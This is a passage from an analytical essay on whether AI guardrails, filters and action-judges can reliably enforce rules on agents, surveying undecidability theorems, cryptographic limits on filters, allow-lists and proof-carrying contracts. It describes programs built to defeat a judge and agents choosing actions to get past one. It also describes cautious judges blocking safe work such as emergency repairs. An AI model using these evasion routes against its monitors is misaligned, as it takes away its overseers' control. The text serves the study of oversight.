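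Coding agents often don't meet that condition, because they submit a whole script as one action. A judge reading the script has to predict what it will do, whereas a sandbox that intercepts each operation does not. The exact guarantee also covers only harm that consists of a named action. Writing a file is an ordinary operation, but the file may contain a program that someone else will run. To enforce a rule against delivering harmful programs, the judge again has to predict a program's behaviour from its text.

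### Which rules evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle examines what a judge could achieve if every verdict had to rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. The judge may read a program's code and run it for any length of time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately. The program must never perform a forbidden action. It must keep a secret, which means publishing the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. And it must eventually answer every customer.

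| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Keep the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

If the program takes the forbidden action, the judge will eventually see it by running the program. But to confirm compliance in every case, the judge would have to prove, for each puzzle without a solution, that none exists.

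A judge can't confirm by watching that a program keeps a memo secret, because its reports for two different memos may match so far and differ in the next line. Leaks can be just as hard to confirm. Suppose a program publishes "0" when it receives one memo, but with the other memo it publishes "0" only after it solves a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the second report stays empty, which reveals which memo the program received. But the judge can't tell an empty report from a late one without a proof that the puzzle has no solution. This result assumes that an outsider learns nothing from the timing of the reports, and a judge that also treated delays as leaks would face a different problem.

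A judge cannot establish whether the duty to answer customers has been met or broken. An answer to today's customer does not show that tomorrow's will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

All three results follow from one general theorem. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category only if a finite record of its visible behavior settles the matter, whatever the program does later. "Obtains a signed approval before its first change" meets this condition, but "never leaks" and "always answers eventually" do not. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need checkable rules to require something the program visibly does.

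However long it is, a rulebook that certifies only safe programs will fail to certify some safe program of about its own length. This program searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and act unsafely. The rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, so no certificate exists, and the program safely searches forever without doing anything else.

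### What a time limit changes

Many real systems limit how long a program may run. A judge can then answer any question about forbidden actions by running the program in a sandbox for the full time and seeing what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a judge that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as the limit, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another.

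The proof uses a program that contains a copy of the judge and runs it on the program's own text. If the verdict is "safe" and time remains, the program performs the forbidden action. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program does nothing. The judge can avoid being wrong only by taking so long that the program has no time left to act.

Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight simple judges and tried time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the judge that ran its program for the full time was right and the other seven were wrong, including one that ran its program for half the time.

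No method of reading a script is both always right and, in the worst case, much faster than running the script in a sandbox. A judge that takes two seconds to assess a script that may run for an hour must therefore make mistakes on some scripts or decline to decide, though its fast verdicts can still be useful. Some actions also can't be tested by running them, since a sandbox cannot show how a colleague will respond to an email.

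Assuming finite memory helps no more than assuming finite time. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in principle a judge can run any program until it breaks the rule or repeats a state. But in the worst case, the judge's work grows in proportion to the number of states, and a program with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

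### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often the obstacle arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost at once.

Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare in random programs but certain to appear in programs written to defeat the judge.

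The test for the rule about secrets wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how far beyond 64 steps it ran. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

Random instructions are not much like the scripts that coding agents write, which are longer and often wait for a date or a message before acting. Pérez-Acle also left out programs whose true status the available methods could not establish, which may include some of the hardest. The simulations support the claim that hard cases rarely arise by accident, but they do not measure the miss rate of any judge in use.

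### A payment that needs a later confirmation

Ray's theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?* is about which rules a judge can enforce perfectly if it approves or blocks each action before it takes effect. Perfect enforcement means stopping every violation and never interfering with an agent that is following the rule. The actions are irreversible, so the judge cannot take back an approval.

By the theorem, the judge can enforce a rule in this way only if every violation becomes evident after a finite number of actions, and the judge can recognise that point from the actions so far. A spending cap qualifies because any violation occurs at a particular payment. The judge approves every action before that payment and then blocks it.

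Ray contrasts this with the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. If the judge approves a payment the agent proposes, the confirmation may never come, and the judge cannot retrieve the money. If the judge blocks it, it has interfered with an agent that might have confirmed the payment a moment later. The rule is never definitely broken after the payment, because the confirmation could still arrive.

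A system can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releasing both. Another option is to reverse the order and forbid any payment that has no confirmation yet. An ordinary judge can enforce that version, because an unconfirmed payment breaks it immediately. Both remedies delay the payment, and neither works if the confirmation can exist only after the money has arrived, as with a receipt from the seller.

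Another version would forbid every other action between a payment and its confirmation. A judge can enforce this too, but if the agent stops working, the payment stays unconfirmed.

The theorem also assumes that the judge answers every question of meaning correctly, so real judges can enforce less than it allows.

Even checking the rules can be impossible. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and trigger a rule at zero, no procedure can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A company using such a language therefore has no general way to find out whether a prohibition is useless. Such a procedure does exist for a more limited language whose counters only go up and are each compared only with fixed numbers. This language can still express spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

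### When the judge is too slow

A question can have an answer that a judge doesn't have time to find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are judges that check a language model's inputs or outputs without access to its internals. The paper's proofs rely on the cryptographic assumption that some calculations take a certain minimum amount of time, whatever method is used.

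One theorem about input filters shows that, for some models, there are harmful requests that no filter can tell apart from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. This matches common practice, in which a small, fast model screens requests to a much larger one. Blocking whatever looks suspicious doesn't help, because the harmful requests look the same to the filter as the harmless ones, so it would have to block both.

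The theorem about outputs covers filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when the harm depends on something that takes far more computation to work out than the filter has, such as the long-term effects of a business plan. For some models, no such filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones.

The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model. It argues that developers should spend at least as much on safety as on capability. More computing power would remove the obstacle in the theorem about inputs, but not the one in the theorem about outputs, which applies even to filters more powerful than the model.

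Both theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any company's model is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, including one that its developer built badly or dishonestly. They also point to cryptography, where weaknesses that first seemed artificial later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. In Ball and colleagues' own experiments, attacks inspired by the theory got past existing filters.

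The defence is strongest for an auditor who has to rely on a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. It is weaker for a developer who trained the model and can examine its internals, because the theorems don't cover a judge with that access. The theorem about outputs also relies on a specially constructed kind of harm, which is much harder to recognise than deleting a database.

### The objection to Scientist AI

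Ball and colleagues apply their results to Scientist AI, a guardrail proposed by Bengio's group that estimates the probability of harm and has no goals of its own. The theorem about inputs implies that a guardrail much weaker than the agent cannot reliably block every harmful request. Bengio's group accepts that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. Ball and colleagues then ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent when a trustworthy system of similar ability and cost is available.

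They also argue that a judge may need to act, because carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, and a system that only predicts cannot do that.

LawZero's 2026 safety case does not remove the objection about computing power, because it sets aside honest mistakes that come from too little computation.

A plausible reason to still use the agent alongside the judge is that predicting well and acting well are different jobs. An agent may take many steps of reasoning to find a plan that a judge of equal ability can assess once. This reason holds only if plans are easier to check than to find, and the theorem about outputs describes a case in which they are not.

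### Judging fewer kinds of action

One reply to the impossibility proofs is that a judge doesn't need to classify every possible program. Pérez-Acle proves that a judge can do its job perfectly if there is a checkable list that contains everything it must approve and nothing it must block. The list can include or omit safe programs that the judge doesn't have to approve.

Linux uses this approach for small programs that extend its core. A verifier admits only the ones it can prove safe. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that agents working in a single field should have similar fixed rules because risk-averse companies need guarantees. It also acknowledges the concern that restrictions make agents less able to complete their tasks.

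A safe list can leave out a larger share of safe machines as the machines become more complex. Pérez-Acle measured this across all possible machines of a very simple type. The crudest list, which includes only machines that contain no forbidden action, included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more refined list would include more.

Another way to restrict the question is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that safety is undecidable without a time limit, but that a verifier can check it efficiently over a fixed number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that goes wrong after those steps.

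### A proof with every action

Another reply is to require the agent, rather than the judge, to show that an action is harmless. In *proof-carrying code*, an idea from 1997, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a stated rule. Checking the proof is routine, even when finding it is very difficult.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends this to the actions of AI agents. Before each tool call, the agent must prove that the call will comply with a contract the agent has agreed to. If it cannot, the call does not run. The checker relies on the proof rather than the agent's honesty, so the contract holds even if the agent is malicious. A more capable agent can find more proofs without requiring a more complex checker.

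This approach rules out every safe action for which the agent finds no proof. Someone also has to write the contract and an accurate model of what each tool does. In the branch example, a contract could forbid deleting any branch that a colleague has changed in the past 90 days, and an agent could prove from the server's records that a deletion complies. But the proof would not show that the colleague no longer needs a branch they last changed 100 days ago.

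### Blocking whatever lacks a certificate

Both the restricted list and the demand for proofs depend on blocking anything that lacks a certificate. If the certificates are sound, the miss rate for the stated rule is zero, even against an agent that searches for the judge's mistakes. But whenever the rule is undecidable, the judge also blocks infinitely many safe programs, and no improvement can make that number finite.

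The practical concern is which safe actions the judge blocks. Amer and colleagues warn that a cautious judge may withhold the information people need to recognise a danger, repair damage or discover that the rule itself is wrong. If an agent maintains servers, the judge might block an unusual emergency repair that it cannot certify as safe, which would leave the system broken.

### Guarantees from the start

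*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. It argues that developers could instead start with a small set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems that have the property by construction.

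Melo and colleagues also want every such system to stop after a limited number of steps. A single pass through a neural network always ends, but an agent calls the network in a loop that may never end. Limiting the loop makes questions about the agent's behaviour decidable, though answering them may still be impractical. A network that takes *L* bits of input has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, so checking them all is impossible for any useful *L*. They suggest leaving the agent with only about 32 possible final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

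As a more practical option, Melo and colleagues propose running a judge on each output and replacing anything it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, but it requires extra computation and loses some accuracy. This is the filter again, and its guarantee is only as good as the judge. They recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

Building an agent from proven parts would mean giving up the method that produced today's agents, in which developers train a large network and then study what it does. The approach also needs a precise formal statement of the property to prove, which is easy to write for "halts within a million steps" but not for "respects what the user meant." Melo and colleagues do not demonstrate a capable agent built this way.

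### Worst cases and ordinary use

None of these theorems implies that a judge will often be wrong. As Amer and colleagues stress, a judge can err on infinitely many outputs and still have a tiny average error, because those outputs may almost never occur. Suppose that 100,000 different requests make up 99.9% of what agents submit to a judge. A judge that approves only the safe requests on this list, and blocks everything else, never approves an unsafe request and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of all requests. Such a list exists for every rule and every pattern of use. Nobody has a general method for deciding which requests belong on it, although people can often tell in particular cases.

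Restricted systems can also be much easier to check than the general case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about alignment overall, argues that the computational limits rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

The measured failures of today's judges have more ordinary causes, such as the missing ownership rules in AmPermBench.

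The theorems matter more when an agent chooses its actions to get past the judge, because the judge's average error then no longer limits the harm. They show that every judge fails on some programs, and in some cases how to construct those programs. They don't show whether a particular agent would look for such programs or find a useful one. For rules about meaning or effects, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, with the conditions of use and the kind of adversary for which it holds, instead of promising that a system will never do something.
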